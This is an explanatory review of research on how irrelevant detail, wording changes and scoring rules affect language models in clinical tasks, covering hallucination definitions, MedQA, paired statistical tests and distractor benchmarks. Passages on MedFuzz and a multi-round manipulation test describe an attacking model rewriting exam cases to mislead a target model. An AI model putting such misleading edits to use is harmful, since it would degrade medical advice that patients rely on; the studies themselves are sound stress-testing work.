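# How Irrelevant Detail, Prompt Wording and Note Length Affect Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks

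## What are prompt sensitivity and hallucination in clinical tasks, and how are they measured?

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Clinics use them to draft visit notes, summarise charts and answer patients' messages, and researchers test them on medical exam questions. Two faults come up repeatedly in this work. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output that follows from a change in its input, and it counts as a fault when the input change had no medical meaning. Hallucination is output that the supplied text does not support, or that is medically false. Both make a model hard to rely on. They may also share a cause, if irrelevant detail in the input makes a model both answer worse and make more things up, but checking this requires measuring the two faults separately.

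### The tasks and the prompt

Most of the research uses four kinds of task. In an exam-style case, the model reads a paragraph about a patient and picks a diagnosis or treatment, usually from a list. In patient-message tasks, it reads a patient's message and recommends a next step, such as home care or a visit. In extraction, it pulls facts such as medications or test results out of a note. In summarisation, it turns a long record or a recorded conversation into a short text.

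The prompt is everything the model receives: the instructions, the clinical text and the question. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 sets of clinical text, and each prompt joined a task instruction to a note or a patient's query. The model gets one continuous text, with nothing to mark which sentences matter.

Some sensitivity is necessary. If "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain", the advice should change, and a model that answered "see a doctor today" to every message would be consistent but useless. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) tests for this useful sensitivity by pairing notes edited so that the evidence favours a different answer with controls that have an irrelevant edit of the same length. A good model should respond to the new evidence and ignore the irrelevant edit.

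*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) defines the fault as sensitivity to changes that preserve meaning. It can be hard to tell whether a change does preserve meaning. Swapping a patient's sex, for example, alters only a few words but changes how likely some diseases are. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, therefore keeps only the cases in which the clinicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. The models' accuracy still fell on those cases, mostly by nearly as much as before the others were excluded. The majority verdict is a good but imperfect standard, because a case can become somewhat more worrying without changing it.

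Other changes don't need a panel of clinicians to judge them. A remark about a relative's pet is clearly irrelevant, and benchmarks that add distractor sentences (irrelevant sentences inserted on purpose) are meant to use cases that clear. Researchers plant false details, such as a blood test that does not exist, for a different reason, which is to see whether the model repeats them.

### Wrong answers, hallucinations and omissions

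Take an invented note of a phone call:

> A 58-year-old woman phones about a left calf that has been painful and swollen for two days. She flew home from Singapore last week and had a bleeding stomach ulcer in March. She has no chest pain or breathlessness. Her sister has just adopted a greyhound.

A clinic asks a model to summarise the call and to add whether a doctor should see her today. One should, because a swollen calf after a long flight may mean a blood clot. A good output would be:

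> 58-year-old woman with two days of pain and swelling in the left calf, after a long flight last week. Bleeding stomach ulcer in March. No chest pain or breathlessness. See today.

An omission is clinically important content that is in the source but missing from the output, so leaving out the greyhound does not count as one.

If the output also included the sentence "A scan of the leg last year was normal", it would contain a hallucination, although the advice would still be right and nothing would be missing. If it instead left out the ulcer, every remaining word would be true and the advice would still be right, but a doctor who treats clots with blood-thinning drugs would not see the fact that makes those drugs dangerous for this patient. If it kept all the facts but ended with "Can wait until next week", the answer would be wrong even though nothing was invented or left out.

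Real models can also have similar hallucination rates but very different omission rates. Wu and colleagues scored the written reasoning of four models on three hospital-record tasks. Llama-3.3-70B hallucinated in 25.4% of its outputs and Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, in 27.5%, but omissions appeared in 3.0% of the Llama outputs and 87.8% of the Me-LLaMA outputs.

### What counts as a hallucination

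The scan in the example is unsupported because the note doesn't mention it, though the claim could be true of some patient. A medically false statement is wrong whichever patient the note describes. The model would have made this kind of error if it had written "a clot in the calf cannot reach the lungs", a general claim rather than one about this woman's history. A reader can find the unsupported scan by checking the note, but needs medical knowledge to recognize that the claim about clots is false.

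Studies define hallucination differently. The scoring instructions of Wu and colleagues count both unsupported and medically false content. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check only whether each sentence of a generated note had evidence in the consultation transcript. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, list the loss of key details as a type of hallucination, but their counts cover only unsupported and contradicted facts, each counted separately. Among seven small open models that each summarised 100 discharge reports, DeepSeek-v2 had the fewest unsupported facts (46) but the second most contradicted ones (102), so its ranking depends on which type is counted.

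One commercial developer uses "hallucination" to mean output that does not fit the required format. It claims that its system, JEV, which picks from a fixed list of options instead of writing text, is free of hallucinations in this sense. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested JEV in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, and it got 149 of 1,273 exam questions wrong.

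The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model write a visit note from each of 100 consultation transcripts. A language-model judge then checked every claim in the notes under two sets of rules. The strict rules flagged anything not explicitly stated in the conversation. The clinically informed rules accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, and the judge could also look terms up in medical vocabularies. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict rules and 9.1% under the informed rules, and human annotators put it at 10.4%.

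So the rate fell by almost three quarters while the notes stayed the same. In the study's worked example, the difference came from the strict judge flagging statements that could not reasonably be called inventions. The patient said he had some nausea and no vomiting, and the judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" was not in the transcript. He took Zestril, and the judge flagged lisinopril, which is the same drug. It also flagged "peptic ulcer disease", which the doctor had never named, although the doctor had stopped the man's ibuprofen and ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers.

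The informed rules are also questionable. They allow "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", which the doctor never mentioned, because guidelines recommend it. The referral is sensible, but a visit note is supposed to record the plan the doctor actually made. Asgari and colleagues also found major hallucinations, those that could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, most often in the plan section. The sample note printed with the visit-note study lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history, a measure of how much the patient smoked, when he had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. The study's list of worked claims omits this one. The 9.1% and 10.4% figures are averages, so they could be close even if the judge and the annotators flagged different claims.

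*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread must come from differences between the models and tasks, but nobody can tell how much until the studies use the same rule for counting hallucinations.

The low end of that range matches the figure from Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions of 1,712 out of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages can't be compared directly because they have different denominators, and transcripts are much longer than notes. Across the 450 notes, there were about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note, so omissions were about nine times as common, whereas comparing the percentages would give a little over twice. The doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations as major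 but only 16.7% of the omissions, so a single hallucination is more dangerous than a single omission. Major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. These results come from one older model, GPT-4, in 18 different set-ups, so they are a better guide to method than to how current systems perform.

### MedQA and the limits of a multiple-choice score

Many tests of prompt sensitivity start from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock exams that were freely available online, and set aside 1,273 of them for testing. Each question has four options. In a typical example, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, and the other details include a recent trip on which he had unprotected sex, his well-controlled diabetes and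 his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. The answer is chlamydia, so the trip is relevant and the mother's arthritis is not, though lupus, another autoimmune disease, is one of the wrong options. Because exam writers already include irrelevant details like this, an ordinary MedQA score reflects some ability to ignore them.

In 2020 the best system scored 36.7%. In October 2026 the best configuration that Freyer and colleagues tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 96.86%, with 40 wrong answers out of 1,273. The test appeals to researchers because it has an answer key, scoring is free, and anyone can edit the cases and run them again.

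A practising physician who reviewed a sample for *Medmarks* (2026) found MedQA questions that nobody could answer as written. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 test questions that may depend on a missing image, though dropping them changed scores by about one point at most. The bigger worry is that models may have seen the questions before. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave models only the answer options from MedQA and two similar sets and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model succeeded for 26.8% of questions. Some of those successes may be good guesses from distinctive options, but if a model partly remembers a case, its answers may well change less under small edits than they would for a new patient.

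The main limitation remains that the scored output is a letter. Freyer and colleagues instructed their text-writing models to return only A, B, C or D, which leaves no room for an invented blood test to appear in the answer. A model can make up findings in its reasoning and still choose the right letter, or choose the wrong one without making anything up. A drop in MedQA accuracy after someone adds a distractor sentence is therefore not evidence of hallucination.

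Removing the answer options has limited value. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 questions, and mean accuracy over twelve models dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop is surely real, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it, but part probably comes from questions that depend on their options. One MedQA question asks which of the following is most likely associated with the cause of a man's weakness, and the key is a mutation in the SOD1 gene. Without the list, many other answers would also be true. Checking only whether a free-text answer matches the key also leaves hallucinations uncounted.

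### The paired test

Studies of prompt sensitivity mostly use paired tests, in which the same model answers the same case with and without a change to the prompt. For example, a researcher might run 200 cases through a model, then add an irrelevant sentence to each case and run them again.

| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 150 | 22 |
| **Wrong without it** | 6 | 22 |

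Accuracy fell eight percentage points, from 86% (172 of 200 cases) without the sentence to 78% (156 of 200) with it. But 28 cases, or 14%, changed between right and wrong. Six of these went from wrong to right, which offset six of the 22 that went from right to wrong. The model may have changed its answer in more than 28 cases, because it may have switched from one wrong option to another in the 22 cases it got wrong both times.

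McNemar's test asks whether the imbalance between 22 and 6 could be luck. It ignores every case with the same result both times. If the sentence made no difference to accuracy, a case that changed would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the 28 should split roughly 14 and 14. The statistic is the squared difference divided by the number of changed cases:

(22 − 6)² / 28 = 256 / 28 = 9.1

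Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 9.1 or more about one time in 400. Treating the two runs as separate groups of 200 patients would give a statistic of only 4.3 from the same data, because that comparison ignores that both runs used the same cases.

The simple formula is unreliable when few cases change. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives about one in 270 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too cautious. They favour the mid-p test, a variant that falls between the exact version and the simple formula, which tends to raise too many false alarms. The choice of test makes no practical difference in this example.

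McNemar's test does not measure stability. If 14 cases had gone each way, the statistic would be zero and accuracy would be unchanged, even though an irrelevant sentence had switched the model between right and wrong on 28 patients. Something similar happens when two systems are compared on the same questions. Freyer and colleagues found 60 questions that only JEV got right and 70 that only a rival, Luna Decisions, got right. The gap in accuracy was 0.79 points, with no evidence of a real difference, although one system was right and the other wrong on 130 questions.

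Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a count of changed answers needs a further check. In three identical runs of 13 systems, Freyer and colleagues found that the share of questions answered the same way every time ranged from 92.3% to 100%. If ten of the 200 cases would have changed anyway, the added sentence did not cause all 28 changes. *Instability Floors* (2026) therefore measures how often answers flip when nothing has changed and uses that rate as the floor for comparison. McNemar's test avoids this problem because random flips are equally likely in either direction when the change has no effect on accuracy.

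### How clinicians and model judges score free text

Summaries and advice have no answer key, so people have to check them. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check every sentence, and a clinician with over 20 years of experience settled their disagreements. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) split hospital summaries into short statements, and three clinicians marked each one as supported by the patient's record, not supported or not addressed. Marking the 13,290 statements took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours.

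The three clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time on single claims from model-written summaries, but only 34.0% of the time on claims that at least one of them had marked "not supported". Selecting claims this way lowers agreement, because it leaves out every claim that all three accepted. But a hallucination rate is a count of claims marked "not supported", so a rate based on one reader's judgments may be unreliable.

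A cheaper option is a model judge, a language model that receives the source, the output and a set of scoring rules. Chung and colleagues built a judge that matched the clinicians' final, pooled labels up to 92.7% of the time. They say this suggests that it checks facts better than the average clinician, which is a generous reading because pooled labels contain less noise than the individual opinions behind the 88.5%. In a study by Wu and colleagues, a clinical expert reviewed a judge's verdicts on 200 outputs and upheld 97.2% of its hallucination flags. That figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations the judge missed.

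The main concern with using models as judges is that they may miss errors. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which is not a clinical study, seven model judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that should not have mattered, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the meaning. Clinical errors are often small changes in wording that alter the meaning. About 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found were negations, which mostly contradicted what people had said in the consultation. Dropping the "no" from "no chest pain", for example, records a symptom the patient does not have. If judges of clinical text share this weakness, the hallucination rates they produce are too low, and clinicians who audit them need to read the outputs the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

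## How much accuracy does an irrelevant sentence cost?

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics word problems. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, so a year's supply costs $48. The researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960.

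Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the edited ones when it wrote out its steps first. Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems, since they kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. With the same prompt, Codex solved 60.3% of ordinary problems from the same source, so some of the 95% was probably luck, and any edit could have lowered it.

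Codex scored 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it stayed on the topic of the problem. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a later benchmark, GSM-PLUS, in which useless but on-topic sentences also lowered the scores of larger and more advanced models.

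### MedDistractQA

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, applied the idea to medicine with MedDistractQA, an edited version of the MedQA exam questions. For each question, they took a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer, had GPT-4o write a sentence that used the term but had no clinical value, and added that sentence to the case.

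In the nonliteral version, one of the benchmark's two versions, the added sentence uses the term in a non-medical sense. In one case, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the model must identify the kind of virus responsible. In the added sentence, the patient jokes that a favourite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a hint and wrongly chose a virus with single-stranded DNA.

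In the bystander version, the added sentence contains a medical detail about someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a pet. In one case, a 46-year-old man arrives drowsy, smelling of alcohol and slurring his speech, and the added sentence mentions that his aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated the candy as evidence and wrongly chose low blood sugar as his diagnosis.

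The researchers tested 29 models and scored only the chosen option, so their results concern accuracy alone. Every model did worse. The falls ranged from 2.2 to 17.8 accuracy points with nonliteral sentences and from 1.3 to 17.9 points with bystander sentences. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, lost far more on average than proprietary ones:

| Type of model | Average fall, nonliteral (points) | Average fall, bystander (points) |
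|---|---|---|
| Open, general (18 models) | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, medical (3 models) | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary (8 models) | 3.8 | 3.7 |

These figures measure the accuracy lost when the irrelevant sentence names a wrong answer. The remark about the sister's greyhound in the phone note above doesn't name one, so it would probably lower accuracy less. The mathematics results support this, since off-topic sentences did less damage there. So does *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark that kept the most misleading of many candidate sentences for each question. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on it.

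On average, accuracy fell by 10.1 points on questions about diagnosis but rose by 1.4 points on questions about health systems and patient safety. The drop makes sense because a stray disease name can be mistaken for the answer to a diagnosis question. The small rise may just be noise.

Some of the models Vishwanath and colleagues tested lost only one or two points on sentences written to mislead them. That would be hard to explain if those models couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant clinical information at all, so Vishwanath and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language models natively lack the mechanisms to do so. The results fit better with all the models having this ability to some degree and the weaker ones applying it unreliably.

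### Medical training, retrieval and instructions

Across all the models in the MedDistractQA study, medical fine-tuning made no significant difference to how much accuracy models lost when given an irrelevant sentence. But the study included only three open medical models, too few to detect anything except a large effect.

Models built on the same base, Llama-3-8B, allow a closer comparison. One medical version, Meerkat, lost significantly less accuracy than the base model. Another, UltraMedical, seemed to lose more, but the difference could be chance. When Hong and colleagues reran MedDistractQA with a different way of reading the models' answers, Meerkat had only a modest advantage, losing 9.1 points against 10.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The label "medical fine-tuning" evidently covers many different training methods and is, on its own, a poor guide to whether a model will resist distraction.

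Vishwanath and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which software looks up a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt. They added the most similar paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, to each unedited question. The change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 10.3 points to a rise of 1.9. Adding sound medical text therefore often lowered accuracy, though on average by less than a distractor sentence did.

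The researchers suggest that this surprising result occurs because the textbook paragraph acts as another distraction. The evidence is fairly weak. Models that lost more accuracy to the distractor sentences also tended to lose more to the textbook paragraph, but the relationship explained less than a fifth of the variation between models. The study also tried only one simple form of retrieval. A paragraph can resemble a question just because it describes a similar disease, so a system that searched for the specific fact in doubt might do better.

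Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect on MedDistractQA, although a similar instruction had raised Codex's score on mathematics problems by more than five points. Hong and colleagues found similar results to MedDistractQA's with three open models, whose scores on questions containing distractions changed by −1.1 to +0.5 points. The instruction is easy to add, but a clinic shouldn't rely on it.

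### The neurosurgery board questions

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) applied the nonliteral method to a question bank that the Congress of Neurological Surgeons supplied for the study. Trainees use these questions to prepare for their board exams, and models are probably less likely to have memorised them than the public MedQA questions. The researchers tested 28 models on the 2,904 questions that remained after they removed those with images or other attachments.

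Every model again did worse with the added sentence. General open models fell by between 5.6% and 20.4%, and proprietary models by between 1.4% and 6.7%. The charts suggest that these are percentage points of accuracy. Of the six models that passed the exam without the added sentences, one failed with them. A model that started close to the pass mark could fail after only a small drop.

The results are useful mainly because they repeat the MedDistractQA pattern on different and more specialised questions. The two studies aren't fully independent, since much of the same team worked on both and GPT-4o wrote the irrelevant sentences in both.

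### Stronger models lose less

In both studies, models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less accuracy. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.76 in MedDistractQA and 0.66 in the neurosurgery study. One likely reason is that an irrelevant sentence is less likely to change a model's answer when the model strongly favors the correct one. But the strongest and weakest models also differ in size, training data and training methods, and a correlation can't show which of these matters.

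The nine open models that Hong and colleagues ran on MedDistractQA lost between 7.2 and 13.1 points of accuracy, and size alone doesn't explain much of the variation. Llama-3.1-8B fell 7.2 points, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model with over three times as many parameters, fell 8.1.

Reasoning seems to help, but it depends on the kind. The two models that Vishwanath and colleagues single out as the most robust, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both had training in extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, can run with its built-in "thinking" mode on or off. Its accuracy fell 13.1 points with the mode off and 7.5 with it on. Asking it to reason step by step with the mode off helped very little, and accuracy still fell 12.0 points. Vishwanath and colleagues also found that small models trained to copy the written reasoning of larger ones had lower baseline scores and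 lost more accuracy when bystander sentences were added.

There is less evidence on the newest models. The strongest proprietary models named in the MedDistractQA results date from the first half of 2025. The most recent proprietary model in any of the studies here that added irrelevant details is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested for stability rather than accuracy. If the trend continues, the leading models of late 2026 should lose less accuracy than o3 did.

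A small loss could still matter for models that make few errors. The best system Freyer and colleagues tested got 40 of 1,273 MedQA questions wrong. If a distractor sentence lowered that system's accuracy by 1.3 points, the smallest fall in the bystander test, it would get about 57 wrong, roughly 40% more. This is a hypothetical calculation, and the real loss could be zero or well above 1.3 points.

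### Hospitalisation risk scores in psychiatry

Exam questions have one right answer, but clinics may also want a model to estimate a patient's risk as a number. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score how likely psychiatric patients were to need hospital care. They generated 50 artificial patient profiles with 15 features each, such as diagnosis, depression rating and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 details, five at a time, that should matter little or not at all, such as eye color, pet preference and whether the patient likes chocolate.

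Each profile therefore had 11 versions. The researchers ran every version through Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini with four styles of prompt, and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

No correct score exists for an invented patient, so the audit measures stability. For each patient, the researchers averaged the five scores for a version with added details, averaged the five scores for the original profile, and took the absolute difference:

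instability = | average score with added details − average score without them |

If a patient's average moves from 6.0 to either 6.4 or 5.6, the instability is 0.4 in both cases.

The first five details produced the largest jump in every model, and further details added less. Panda and colleagues take this to mean that models are more sensitive to the presence of irrelevant information than to its amount. They warn that most real records may already contain enough noise to make the scores unreliable.

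That reading is doubtful, because the formula would produce a similar pattern by itself. It compares the original profile with itself, so that profile's instability is exactly zero. Every other version also picks up ordinary run-to-run variation, which the formula counts as instability, so some of the first jump must come from that variation. A second set of runs on the original profiles would have shown how much, but the 44,000 runs do not include one.

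The curve could also flatten because the features' effects partly cancel out. When asked how much each feature contributed, models in the audit gave −0.2 for donating blood, −0.5 for being bilingual, +0.1 for using public transport and +0.5 for having a driving licence. If small effects raise or lower the score at random, their total tends to grow with the square root of their number, so the first batch would move the score about as far as the next three combined. This explanation is also unproven because, as the researchers acknowledge, the stated contributions may not be what changed the scores.

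Instability that keeps growing as more details are added is stronger evidence, since random variation alone would not cause that. Growth was significant in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the usual threshold, and in eight at the stricter threshold that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. These results don't support the abstract's claim of a significant increase across all models and prompts. GPT-4o mini showed significant growth with all four prompts. Claude met the stricter threshold only with the neutral prompt, and Gemini didn't meet it with any prompt.

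The style of the prompt also changed the results. A "logical" prompt, which asked for explicit causal relationships, gave the highest average instability, and a prompt that told the model to act as a clinical expert gave the lowest. The logical prompt raised instability overall for Gemini, but for Claude it changed how instability developed as details accumulated. Panda and colleagues suggest that the logical prompt did worst because it made models assign a number to every feature. The cause is probably something else in the wording, though, because the clinical-expert prompt also required contributions that add up exactly, and it was the most stable.

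Some of the added details may also be relevant. A psychiatrist could reasonably take an interest in whether a person has a driving licence or speaks a second language, since either might reflect their independence or social contacts. Eye color is a much better test because it is more clearly irrelevant.

### Similar terms, different tests

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that "distractors" lower the accuracy of medical models, but it uses the word for plausible wrong answer options. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on questions with one right and one wrong option, then added a second and a third wrong option without changing the description of the patient.

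Pooling these results with those from MedDistractQA would be a mistake, because adding answer options lowers accuracy even for someone who guesses. A random guesser would be right 50% of the time with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four, a drop of 17 points and then eight. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, lost 14 and then seven points on MedQA, so much of its decline could come from the lower chance of guessing correctly. The 72B version lost seven and then four. An irrelevant sentence doesn't change the number of options, so this effect can't explain a fall in MedDistractQA accuracy.

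Guo and colleagues found a different weakness. When they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in a set of difficult real-world cases, GPT-5.2 chose that option only about half the time. This test measures whether a model rejects bad options and does not involve irrelevant detail.

In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite MedQA cases by adding patient characteristics meant to mislead another model without changing the correct answer. The attacking model had up to five attempts and received the target model's reasoning and confidence after each failure. The final score therefore reflects the worst of several attempts, whereas MedDistractQA measures the effect of one fixed sentence, so the two results need separate treatment. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored around the human average of 76.6% after five attempts.

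Some of the additions were also relevant to the diagnosis. In the main example, the attacker added that a boy with sickle cell disease has a family history of thalassemia and that his family comes from a region where another blood disorder, hemoglobin C, is more common. The model switched its answer to hemoglobin C. This was an error because the blood test still indicated sickle cell disease, but family history is evidence about an inherited condition. The researchers compared a few successful attacks with control edits of the same length and structure, and only this attack had an effect clearly greater than chance.

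*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a more aggressive test, in which a median of 94% of initially correct answers became wrong. The attacking system could combine six kinds of manipulation over up to five rounds. Irrelevant narrative was one kind, and others included inverting the question and inserting physiologically impossible values. The test also used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so no wrong answers could become right and offset the losses. The 94% therefore shows what a determined attacker can do and isn't comparable with a fall of 17.9 points from a single sentence.

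### Are the tests too contrived?

One could object that the irrelevant sentences in these experiments are unrealistic. Patients rarely compare novels to single-stranded DNA, and their small talk is unlikely to repeatedly mention the wrong answers to an exam question.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. It reviews 33 studies that tested how well medical models withstand changes to their input. Two physicians judged whether each test resembled something a practising clinician might plausibly ask or write. They said yes for 11 studies, no for 19, and gave a mixed verdict on three. MedDistractQA and MedFuzz were among the 19. The review covers work found up to September 2025, so it doesn't include the psychiatry audit.

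The physicians rejected MedDistractQA for "intentional misrepresentation", their category for tests with an adversarial or deceptive purpose. But a model receives only the text, so the purpose behind a sentence can't affect its answer. The test should be judged by whether similar sentences turn up in practice, and its two versions differ in this respect. The DNA joke is absurd, but the bystander sentences are much more believable because patients do talk about their relatives' illnesses. Vishwanath and colleagues point out that software which drafts notes from recorded visits could include such remarks in the record.

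Chang and colleagues regard stress tests as essential for finding ways a model can fail, but not as a measure of how it performs in routine use. This distinction seems right, because a harsh test can show that a weakness exists and how badly it affects different models. Estimating how many errors the weakness causes in a clinic would also require knowing how often misleading remarks appear there, which MedDistractQA can't show because it puts one in every case.

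So the fall of 17.9 points does not predict how much accuracy a model would lose in a clinic. If only one case in ten contained a comparable sentence, and the others were unaffected, the same model would lose about 1.8 points overall. Real records could also be harder than the test in some ways, since they can contain many irrelevant details at once.

### Doctors and misleading details

Distraction affects doctors too. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) compared ChatGPT with medical residents from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 72 residents diagnosed written cases, some of which included a prominent feature that suggested the wrong disease. For example, one patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father who had had a stomach ulcer, and some residents diagnosed an ulcer.

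| Correct diagnoses | No misleading feature | Feature at the start | Feature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 54% | 39% | 44% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 58% | 25% | 34% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 50% | 33% | 33% |

ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy fell more than the residents' did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model is now old. In two of the other experiments, residents first saw material about a disease that resembled the later cases. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points, while ChatGPT's did not change. Humans and models may therefore have different weaknesses, but these comparisons used only a handful of cases.

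*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 58 medical students. They scored an average of 0.27 out of 1 on ordinary cases, 0.11 when the misleading feature came first and 0.17 when it came last. They also read each word faster when the feature came first, which suggests that some settled on a diagnosis early. The students were instructed to work quickly and told that first impressions are often correct, so the effect may be smaller in calmer conditions.

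Experienced doctors also have trouble. The narrative review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study in which 25 physicians watched videos of consultations with complications such as a patient's limited English or an incorrect suggested diagnosis. The physicians were more likely to miss key information when a consultation had two complications.

These findings weaken the idea that a good clinician simply filters out distractions, but they don't show that doctors and models are equally distractible. Painkillers and a family history make an ulcer more likely, so a doctor who considers one is reasoning sensibly, even if the patient turns out to have cancer. The candy that belongs to an aunt's friend is no evidence about the man in the emergency room, and none of these experiments gave doctors sentences of that kind. Vishwanath and colleagues contrast their models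 with clinicians' ability to ignore such remarks, but they tested no clinicians, so the contrast is a plausible assumption.

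## Does the wording of a message or an instruction change the result?

A model should give the same answer when the medical facts and the task are the same, even if a patient types in capitals with many typos or a clinic phrases its request differently. Some studies test this by changing the patient's text while keeping the instruction fixed, and others change the instruction while keeping the clinical notes fixed.

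### How patients write

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. They swapped the patient's gender or removed it, added typos, extra white space or exclamation marks, and put the text in all lowercase or all capitals. They also had a model rewrite the messages in uncertain or "colorful" (dramatic or slangy) language. Many of the changes represented a group of patients. For instance, typos and extra white space imitated the writing of people with limited English or little experience with computers.

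The messages came from 61 model-written summaries of cancer patients, each with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Four models replied to them: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama-3-8B labeled whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician, or to have something like a lab test.

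The researchers also reran the original messages to measure how often the advice changed even when the message stayed the same, and used that rate as a baseline.

The table shows the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points above a plain rerun. The last column covers patients who needed care according to clinicians, whose answers were available for 60% to 80% of the cases.

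| Change to the message | Advice changed | Less care | Wrongly less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
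| Average | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The 7.3 figure counts changes in both directions, although the university's account, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. If the first two columns are both shares of all patients, a little under three of the 7.3 points were changes towards more care, and the share of patients advised to stay at home rose by only about two points. The researchers also found that overall accuracy did not change, as one would expect if many of the errors offset each other.

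Changes in advice to visit a clinician were more one-sided. The advice changed only 2.8 points more often than on a rerun, but it was withdrawn 3.8 points more often, so it must have been added less often. On the same assumption, the share of patients advised to see a clinician fell by almost five points.

Some of the nine changes may carry a little medical meaning. A patient who sounds unsure about a symptom gives a doctor weaker evidence that it exists. The researchers left out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but gender can matter in less obvious cases too. In one example post, a 55-year-old woman with a fluttering heart asks about medicine to prevent strokes. Doctors have long used a stroke-risk score that counts being female as a risk factor.

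The effects of the typos, white space, exclamation marks and changes of case are harder to dismiss, because these edits have no plausible medical meaning. Simple programs made them, and each changed the advice about managing at home by five to seven points.

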